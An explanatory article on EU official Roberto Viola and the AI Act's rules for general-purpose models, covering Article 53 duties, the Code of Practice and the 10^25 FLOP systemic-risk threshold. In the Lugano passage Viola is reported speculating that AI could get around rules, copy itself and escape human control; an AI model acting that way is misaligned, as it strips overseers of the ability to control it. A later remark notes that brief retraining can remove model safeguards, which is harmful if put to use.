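# Roberto Viola on the EU's general-purpose AI rules and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

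## Who Roberto Viola is and what Viola has said about regulating AI models

Roberto Viola is an Italian engineer and civil servant who has headed DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, since 2015. The department contains the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024. Companies that offer such models in the EU must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The main trigger for these further duties is the amount of computation used in training. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations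 (FLOP), the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" unless the company shows otherwise.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products, as OpenAI did with the models behind ChatGPT. Its provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, estimates this roughly by multiplying the speed of the computers by the number of seconds they ran. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

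### The post and its limits

Viola worked on satellite telecommunications and broadcasting at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999. He then moved to AGCOM, the Italian telecoms and media regulator, and ran it as secretary-general from 2005 to 2012. He was deputy director-general of DG CONNECT for three years before taking over the department, according to his OECD speaker biography, *Roberto Viola*. He is leaving the post or has already left. Eunews (2026) reported in April that he would step down during the year. The EU's official directory still listed him at the end of May (EU Whoiswho, *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (CNECT)*). As of early December 2026, no successor appears to have been publicly named.

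A director-general is the most senior civil servant in a Commission department. Viola directs the staff who draft legislation and write guidelines and who, according to the European Commission, enforce the EU's rules on platforms, digital markets and AI. He cannot make law. The commissioners jointly adopt a proposal, then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend it and decide whether it passes. The Commission also decides whether to fine a model provider and whether to designate a model, which means formally finding that it carries systemic risk.

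Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, is politically responsible for the department. She reports to the Council and Parliament on the digital rules, as in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Under Viola, Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office, which the encyclopedia entry *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists as the first of the department's directorates. Guidelines from the AI Office and speeches by Virkkunen are therefore not statements by Viola, even when his staff drafted them.

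### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, and imposed transparency duties on some others. A company that only supplied a pre-trained model would just have had to cooperate with its customer. Kutterer explains that the drafters assumed the maker of a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its suppliers. They had in mind the models of the time, most of which were trained for a single task, such as classifying images.

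This assumption became harder to hold once a single model could be used in thousands of products built by firms that hadn't trained it. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares such a model (a "foundation model", as it was called in 2023) to a wholesale component in telecoms. Those who wanted rules for the whole production chain wanted them to cover these models too.

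The Council, which represents the member states, left general-purpose AI out of its 2021 draft under the Slovenian presidency. The French presidency added a title on it in 2022, and the Council settled its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, leaving the details to a later implementing act. Regulation would still have depended on high-risk use, so a provider could have escaped it by forbidding such uses in its terms. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before, and Parliament had time to react because it was behind schedule. According to Kutterer's summary, Parliament's June 2023 position would have required providers of foundation models to bring in independent experts and to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people, the environment or democratic institutions.

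The compromise nearly failed over whether to have binding rules for models at all. Talks deadlocked on 10 November 2023 when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models (Bareis, 2023). The three governments favoured "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that followed the negotiations. The Commission and the Spanish presidency each wanted two tiers, and the French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of compliance.

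The political agreement of 8 December 2023 has two tiers, with general duties for all providers and additional duties for those whose models carry systemic risk. Negotiators had discussed compute thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP before they chose 10^25, a figure that remains in dispute. Kutterer disagrees with those who saw the model rules as a break with the Act's risk-based design, arguing that systemic risks by their nature are not tied to one use, so a law based on risk had to add a category for them. This argument is persuasive in principle, but in practice the rules created a new regulated party, the model developer, which the 2021 proposal had barely touched.

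### Viola's statements from 2021 to 2024

Viola has said very little in public about these rules, mainly in a talk from the month of the political agreement. He does not appear to have commented on the 10^25 threshold or on the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance. Most of his other public remarks are general statements about AI regulation.

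The first of these predates the model rules. Days after the Commission published its proposal, Sioli and Viola (2021) defended it as proportionate in *Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation*. They wrote that less than 10% of AI applications would be regulated, close to the 5% to 15% in the Commission's impact assessment, and that those applications would face only five requirements. They did not discuss models, but two of their arguments matter for what Viola said later. They wrote that the list of high-risk uses was meant to limit developers' uncertainty. They also compared the law to a slow-release medicine, because it would lay down general principles and technical standards would supply the detail over the following years.

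By December 2023 Viola was talking about the models themselves. Ten days after the political agreement, he accepted a prize in Lugano and took questions. Fondazione Möbius' *Come regolamentare l’intelligenza artificiale (IA) a beneficio della società* (2023) summarises the event in Italian. According to the summary, Viola thought fixed rules were hard to write because machines seemed able, for the first time, to surpass their makers. He also thought Europe needed an observatory. He named risks including invented answers ("hallucination"), the spread of malware and instruction in making biological weapons. On this account, a regulator has to work on the accuracy of answers and recognise when a use becomes dangerous.

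An audience member then asked whether AI would outgrow the rules. Viola replied that it surely would get around them, and that it might even learn to copy itself and escape human control. But he compared the problem to cybersecurity and expected the community and the panel of experts to stay vigilant and catch whatever came up. He placed a lot of confidence in a panel that did not yet exist, and the summary contains no argument for that confidence beyond the analogy.

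Malware, biological weapons and loss of control are the kind of danger that the Act's second tier addresses. Hallucination fits less well, since small models hallucinate too and the legal definition covers only risks specific to the most capable ones. But the summary is a loose paraphrase, so its wording is weak evidence of exactly what Viola said. In it, he names Parliament and the Commission as the two bodies that decide on EU law and leaves out the Council, a mistake that a director-general is unlikely to have made.

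The local newspaper laRegione covered the same evening in *Intelligenza artificiale all'europea* (2023). In its account, Viola's main example was the web, which was meant to be a universal library until "clever young people from California" thought of making money with it. The newspaper concluded that the public interest has to balance the profit motive, and that this balance was still missing in AI. Viola also argued that knowing how developers trained a model would help what he called the "prompt economy", the businesses that might grow up around writing instructions for AI. He spoke on AI regulation again in January 2024 at the DLD conference in Munich, and DLD published a video of the talk.

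Viola's most cited statement dates from September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. He told Armangau, in *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, that he did not think additional AI regulation was needed. He said the Act was comprehensive and the priority "for the time being" should be enforcing existing rules. He wanted to work with the AI safety offices of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea and Canada as a coalition of like-minded countries. He had expected trouble finding skilled people for the AI Office but had received hundreds of applications.

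At the time, there was nothing to enforce for models. Their providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Viola's remark is best read as opposing new legislation, but it does not commit him to keeping the existing text unchanged. In the same interview, he described the next five years as a time for refining what the Commission had built.

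### Applying the Act and simplifying it

Fourteen months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The Jacques Delors Centre distinguishes the package's two legislative parts, a Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity law and an AI Omnibus that changes the AI Act. The AI Omnibus moved faster. Parliament adopted it in June 2026 and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its most tangible effect is to delay the requirements for high-risk AI. Those for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

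Viola defended the package while it was still being negotiated, in an interview with Puggioni (2026) for *How the EU's digital omnibus could boost SME investment*. He mainly argued that companies worry less about the cost of following rules than about unclear interpretations by different authorities. He added that Europe needed investment as well as simplification, having made a similar point about the limits of rules at a media conference in October 2025. He also mentioned a saving of €5 billion by 2029, which he tied to a single system for companies' reports to authorities. That figure is not an estimate of what model developers would save.

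The reasoning for postponement is largely consistent with "apply the Act". Viola had presented legal certainty as a purpose of the law in 2021, and the slow-release design depended on standards that did not arrive on time. EAIF (2025), which speaks for European AI start-ups, warned a month before the proposal that harmonised standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready well before August 2026. Postponement temporarily spares firms from having to guess what compliance means without those standards.

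But a later deadline does not stop authorities from reading the same provision differently, which was the problem Viola described. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has mainly gained time. For high-risk uses, then, the Commission did depart from the priority of September 2024 when it asked to postpone rules that Viola had wanted applied.

Other critics object that the proposals would mainly benefit large technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the largest technology companies' lobbying positions and traces their influence on the text. *Fewer rules, more innovation*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that global platforms have the data, capital and lawyers to exploit looser rules,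 while start-ups do not. Eyes on Europe's *Digital Omnibus* accepts that simplification helps businesses with procedure, but expects most of the gain to go to companies with the largest infrastructure, many of them not European. Trialoog's *Digital Omnibus* raises a diplomatic concern, noting that by late 2025 the White House was linking relief from metal tariffs to a "rebalanced" digital rulebook.

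The claim about influence is the weaker one, because similar positions do not show who persuaded whom, and European start-ups had also asked for relief. *Deregulatory avant-garde*, published in Internet Policy Review, credits smaller member states, many of which had been sceptical of the EU's digital laws long before the omnibus. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE found the proposal too timid, calling it "largely an administrative clean-up" in *Digital omnibus* (2026). The argument about who benefits is harder to dismiss, especially for the data half of the package, because wider access to data is worth most to those who can already process a lot of it.

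It is weaker for general-purpose models. The heaviest duties for these models fall on the developers of the largest ones, many of them American, and the omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce those duties. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the power to demand access to frontier models would begin on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. Viola's argument for simplification also applies least to this part of the Act, because the AI Office supervises the models for the whole EU and there are no conflicting national interpretations to reconcile. He has not made that distinction. When Puggioni put it to him that US and Chinese companies lead in general-purpose AI, Viola answered that the race was only starting, then talked about AI adoption in industry and test environments for new products.

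## Documentation and copyright duties for every provider

The lower of the Act's two tiers applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires these providers to draw up two sets of documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Digital Omnibus left these duties unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there.

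### What each duty requires

The first set of documentation is for regulators. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers must keep the documentation up to date but hand it over only when the AI Office asks, either for itself or for a national authority. The first formal requests came soon after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026.

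The second set goes to downstream providers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model is responsible for the tool but cannot see how the other firm made the model. Model providers must therefore share information without being asked, including the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the type and origin of its training data. They may still protect trade secrets, but Article 53 doesn't specify how much they can withhold while still giving customers the required "good understanding" of the model.

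The copyright policy concerns a rule in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations only work if developers' web crawlers follow them, so providers must use state-of-the-art technology to detect reservations and must respect them. Article 53 does not create a right to payment. It also does not require providers to publish the policy, so a rights holder such as a newspaper may not know what it contains.

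The training summary is the only one of the four that is public. Providers must fill in an official template, which is partly intended to provide transparency about copyrighted material, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Rights holders can search the summary for signs that a developer used their work, but it does not list individual works, so a novelist or photographer will often find nothing definite.

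### Which models count

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives a small developer nothing to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An explanatory clause in the Act mentions models that have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and are trained on a large amount of data. The Commission chose compute because it reflects both quantities in a single figure, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy.

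The consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative because academic and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. Its eight final examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and falls below the threshold, while the one with the fewest, 600 million, is above it. Near the threshold, the test can therefore contradict the clause on which the Commission based it.

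The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would be general-purpose.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so a product released under a new name in 2026 may still be in the transition period. Outsiders may be unable to tell, because this can depend on unpublished details of the training.

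### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The Commission regards such a company as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A firm that modifies this model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that compute, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a medical software firm trains the model on another 50 billion tokens of clinical text, it uses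 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, so it does not become a provider. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to become one.

Firms that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for most models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The medical firm would then reach the threshold at about 700 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers.

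A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to document its own changes and cover the data it added in its copyright policy and training summary. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on the further duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The rule keeps ordinary adaptation out of the law, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet it for now. But compute is a poor guide to changes in risk, since a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. The guidelines could still be read to treat a company that does this as a provider, though the Commission's FAQ makes that reading harder by presenting the one-third figure as if it were decisive.

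### What open-source release exempts

Providers that release a model as open source do not have to prepare either set of documentation, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

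The Commission interprets "open source" strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Licences that limit use to research, or that require companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users, do not qualify. Offering the model only on the provider's own website, with paid advertisements, counts as charging for it. Providers may still sell optional support and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

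### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 53 leaves companies to work out how to carry out these duties, though the Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with feedback from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to The Decoder. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version, with three in the transparency chapter, five in the copyright chapter and the rest in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

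The transparency chapter mainly saves signatories work by letting them fill in one form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. When the AI Office requests an item, it must state the legal basis and purpose. Signatories that do not know how much energy training consumed must estimate it or record which information they lack.

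Under the copyright chapter published by the European Commission, signatories promise to put their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it. Their crawlers must not get around paywalls and must avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not collect, and other widely adopted machine-readable reservations of rights. Signatories also promise to take proportionate technical steps to stop their trained models reproducing protected works unlawfully, and to handle complaints from rights holders. They are encouraged, but not required, to publish a summary of their policy.

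The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a higher number at the start. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance with Article 53 in other ways. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and requirements stricter than the Act's, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open models, are also not on the list.

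A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 53. It must explain to the AI Office how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it may receive more requests for information. Signing does not guarantee compliance. The Code is meant to serve until harmonised standards are available, and only those standards would give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

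### Viola on AI and the media

Viola's public remarks closest to Article 53 come from a media conference at the European Parliament on 2 October 2025, where he said that "rules are not enough" and called for public and private investment. According to Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect)* (2025), he warned against repeating the mistake of the first wave of the web, when "we largely underestimated" the damage to professional journalism. He wanted Europe to "play the game and not just be the referee", which Eunews explains as training European AI and investing in large computing centres. He also wanted to press ahead with implementing the AI Act.

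These remarks imply that copyright duties alone will not protect the press, and the design of Article 53 supports this. Eunews mentions studies in which almost one in ten people searching for information online stop at the AI summary. A newspaper loses those readers even if the developer respected its reservation of rights during training. The Code's only related provision encourages companies that also run search engines to ensure that reserving rights does not directly harm a site's indexing.

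But investment in AI would not solve the problem by itself. AI summaries from a European system would keep readers away from newspapers as effectively as those from an American one, and building a new computing centre would not compensate publishers for articles that developers have already used. Viola's other proposal addresses the problem more directly. He said the Commission wanted to give media investment "great prominence" in the EU's next long-term budget.

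### Objections from rights holders and industry

Rights holders think that the Commission has weakened the duties in applying them. Two months before the final Code, *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025), by the European creative industries coalition Creativity Works!, accused the Commission of failing to respect "both the spirit and the substance" of the Act. Communia, which campaigns for wider access to culture, made a more specific criticism. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) pointed out that the commitments in the Code's third draft mostly dealt with data from web crawling, although Article 53 requires a policy for copyright law as a whole.

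The final text still has this gap. A signatory must respect rights reservations when it crawls the web or has someone crawl on its behalf, but the commitment does not cover data that a third party scraped independently. The Code notes that copyright law still applies to such data, and that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with it. The Commission's basic answer to rights holders is that they keep every right they had and can go to court. This is legally sound, but it helps little if they can't find out whether a developer used their work.

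In December 2025 the Commission consulted on which machine-readable rights reservations providers should recognise, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). It also convened the signatories to compare ways of preventing infringing outputs, as Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* describes. By June 2026 it was seeking a targeted revision of the Copyright Directive on issues including fair payment for AI uses, according to the telecoms association Connect Europe (2026).

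On 10 March 2026 Parliament called for further duties in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, adopted by 460 votes to 71, according to ITIF, a US think tank that opposes broad mandatory licensing of training data. Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers call for stronger copyright safeguards in AI training* reports that one proposal is an EU register of works used in training and of creators who have opted out. The conference slides *Copyright and wrong* describe another proposal, from the parliamentary report on the subject, under which the law would presume that a provider that fails its transparency duties trained on protected works unless it proved otherwise. This would address the problem of evidence, because developers would no longer benefit from secrecy. The resolution is not binding, and several member states had thought existing law sufficient to encourage licensing if authorities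 enforced it, according to the Council of the EU.

CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the Code disproportionate and said the copyright chapter contained new measures "outside the [AI] Act's remit", as reported by Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. It also argued that companies that signed the Code were worse off than those that did not. The software association BSA was less critical. It welcomed better protection of trade secrets but asked for more time.

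Days later, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) made the opposite case. It said signatories would get more predictability and less paperwork because the Commission would focus on whether they followed the Code. That answers CCIA's complaint about burden better than its complaint about remit. The remit complaint is weakest against the measure on infringing outputs, because Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law in general, and rights reservations are only one part of that. The ban on crawling certain sites is further from the Article's wording. The Commission can reply that signing is voluntary, but its guidelines suggest that companies that don't sign the Code compare their practices with it, so it has some influence over them too.

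## How the 10^25 FLOP threshold works and whether it is the right one

Under Articles 51 and 52, a model falls into the Act's upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP presumption applies to the first condition. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 8 July 2026) left the figure unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

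According to the European Commission, the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve. But the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 stays the same until the Commission changes it. Much of the dispute over the threshold comes from this mismatch.

Under the rules, a model trained with less compute could also count as having high-impact capabilities. But the 2025 guidelines leave the tests for this to later legislation and treat only compute as a reason to notify the Commission. In practice, a model below the threshold enters the upper tier when the Commission designates it.

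### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually learn this early because they have to plan their computing capacity, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute while it develops the model.

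The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP probably has a better chance than one at 10^26. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. The further duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument.

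*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as giving providers a second way to contest a model's classification. High-impact capabilities would be necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The European Commission partly agrees, since it lets providers argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". But providers cannot cite safeguards as one of those reasons, so it is hard to think of a leading model that would qualify.

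The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, probably the panel of experts Viola had in mind in Lugano. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the number of users. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the tier through compute, even if newer models have far surpassed it. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

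*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, even though it took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The paper cites ESM3's specialised inputs and outputs and its state-of-the-art capability. The model's scope is a bigger obstacle than the threshold, because the Commission can only designate general-purpose models, and one that only designs proteins may be too narrow to qualify. A dangerous protein model could therefore fall outside this part of the Act.

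### Which operations count

The six in the formula for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and with 20 trillion it would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

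Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so putting their total parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute. Providers can instead estimate compute by multiplying their chips' running time by their peak speed and by the share of that speed the chips achieve. All operations count equally, regardless of their numerical precision. A developer that switches to faster, less precise arithmetic therefore reaches the threshold sooner on the same chips.

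The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. If the estimate is between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the actual figure could be above or below the threshold.

As a general rule, providers must count toward the total all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any training after the main run. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model), including samples they discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible.

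Suppose the developer of the 6 × 10^24 model uses it to generate 15 trillion tokens privately, keeps the best 2 trillion and trains the model on those. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and the extra training adds 1.2 × 10^24. The model's total is then 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the compute used to generate the discarded text didn't count, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24, below the threshold.

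Providers can leave out the compute they spend on safety testing, which is sensible because counting it would give them a reason to test less. They can also leave out failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. In distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, the compute that went into the original doesn't count either.

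### The Commission's case for the threshold

The official defence of the threshold comes from the European Commission, not from Viola personally. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, presents the figure as a way to capture the most advanced models. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Most start-ups could therefore tell at once that the rule did not apply to them.

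Another advantage of compute is that a developer knows its compute budget before training, whereas it can test a model only once the model exists and count users only after release. The Commission wants to start talking to developers early in a model's development, so it needs a trigger that works at that stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism for pausing AI development, also favours compute because it is objective and allows early intervention. The paper would use capability tests to recalibrate the threshold over time.

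The measurement is less objective for outsiders because the AI Office starts from the provider's own figure. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, examines how regulators could verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones.

Compute is only loosely linked to capability, because two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot if one developer has better data or methods. The Act allows for this by making the threshold a presumption and adding designation by the Commission as a second way to classify a model as posing systemic risk. How well this works depends on how often the Commission has to correct the presumption.

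### Too many models above the line

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

The number of models currently above the threshold is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported 12 in April, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 a month later. Both cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. Such a large increase in a month is unlikely, so the two figures probably cover different sets of models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would help settle the number,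 but the Commission does not appear to have published one yet.

Whether a long list is a problem depends on what the upper tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, so a model well behind them does not belong in that tier. On this view, the threshold should rise as training runs grow.

But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. It becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, and the Commission's answers mention "potential societal adaptation" as something that could change which models qualify. If the Commission raised the threshold only because large training runs had become common, developers could release new models with the same dangerous abilities without having to assess the risks.

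Article 51 is consistent with both views. It requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it adjusts the thresholds. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to single out the leaders. If the aim is to catch dangerous models, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

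For now, a provider whose model is above the threshold but far from the frontier can try to rebut the presumption. This works for a few models but would work badly for dozens, because Article 52 reserves rebuttal for exceptional cases and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

### Capable models below the line

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than burdening a harmless one, and developers can build capable models with less than 10^25 FLOP in several ways. The most obvious is to use better data and training methods. Another is distillation, in which a company could train a small model on the answers of a rival's much larger one. The small model would gain some of the larger model's abilities, but the company would not count the compute that the rival spent on training.

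The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The guidelines mention distillation when explaining why they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model. A smaller, distilled model might therefore get the same classification as the original. The guidelines don't say whether this still holds if the smaller model has a separate training run.

The Act counts only the compute developers use to improve a model before deployment. But a model can often solve harder problems with more compute after release, such as when it works through more steps before answering or its user runs it many times and picks the best result. The European Commission acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it use tools and carry out longer tasks.

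The Commission's remedy for all these cases is designation, which is flexible but slow. Someone has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, and the further duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then, people may have copied an openly released model and removed its safeguards.

Testing capability directly would catch more of these models. The Joint Research Centre released six external studies in October 2025 to inform the Act's implementation, according to the European Commission (2025). One proposes combining a model's scores on existing benchmarks, including difficult science and mathematics questions. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would condense the scores into a few measures of general capability. A model that passed a chosen level would count as high-impact, regardless of how much compute the developer had used.

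This fits the wording of Article 51, which already refers to "indicators and benchmarks". But developers can train a model to do well on known tests, and a test stops distinguishing between the best models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. Regulators would also have to wait until there was a model to test, so benchmarks would work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it. The studies are not Commission policy, and one of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), includes a disclaimer to that effect.

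### Harm and number of users

Compute does not indicate how many people will use a model, although the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reach". Another Joint Research Centre study proposes the number of users as a key indicator and explains how to measure and report it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A model used by much of the population could influence society even if its capabilities were unremarkable.

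It is debatable whether the Commission could designate a model for popularity alone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that only one of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns compute, but it also considers high-impact capabilities essential to systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this view, since it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and the words "or an impact" would add little if capabilities were always necessary. The Commission's broader reading, which includes models with an equivalent impact, therefore seems better, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

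The number of users is a poor substitute for compute as a threshold. It is unknown before release, and it would miss a model that helps a few people do enormous damage. It is more useful for designating a model that has already become popular.

### How the Commission could revise the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It says it could change the figure or add further thresholds. The Joint Research Centre's study on compute recommends regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between them. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act.

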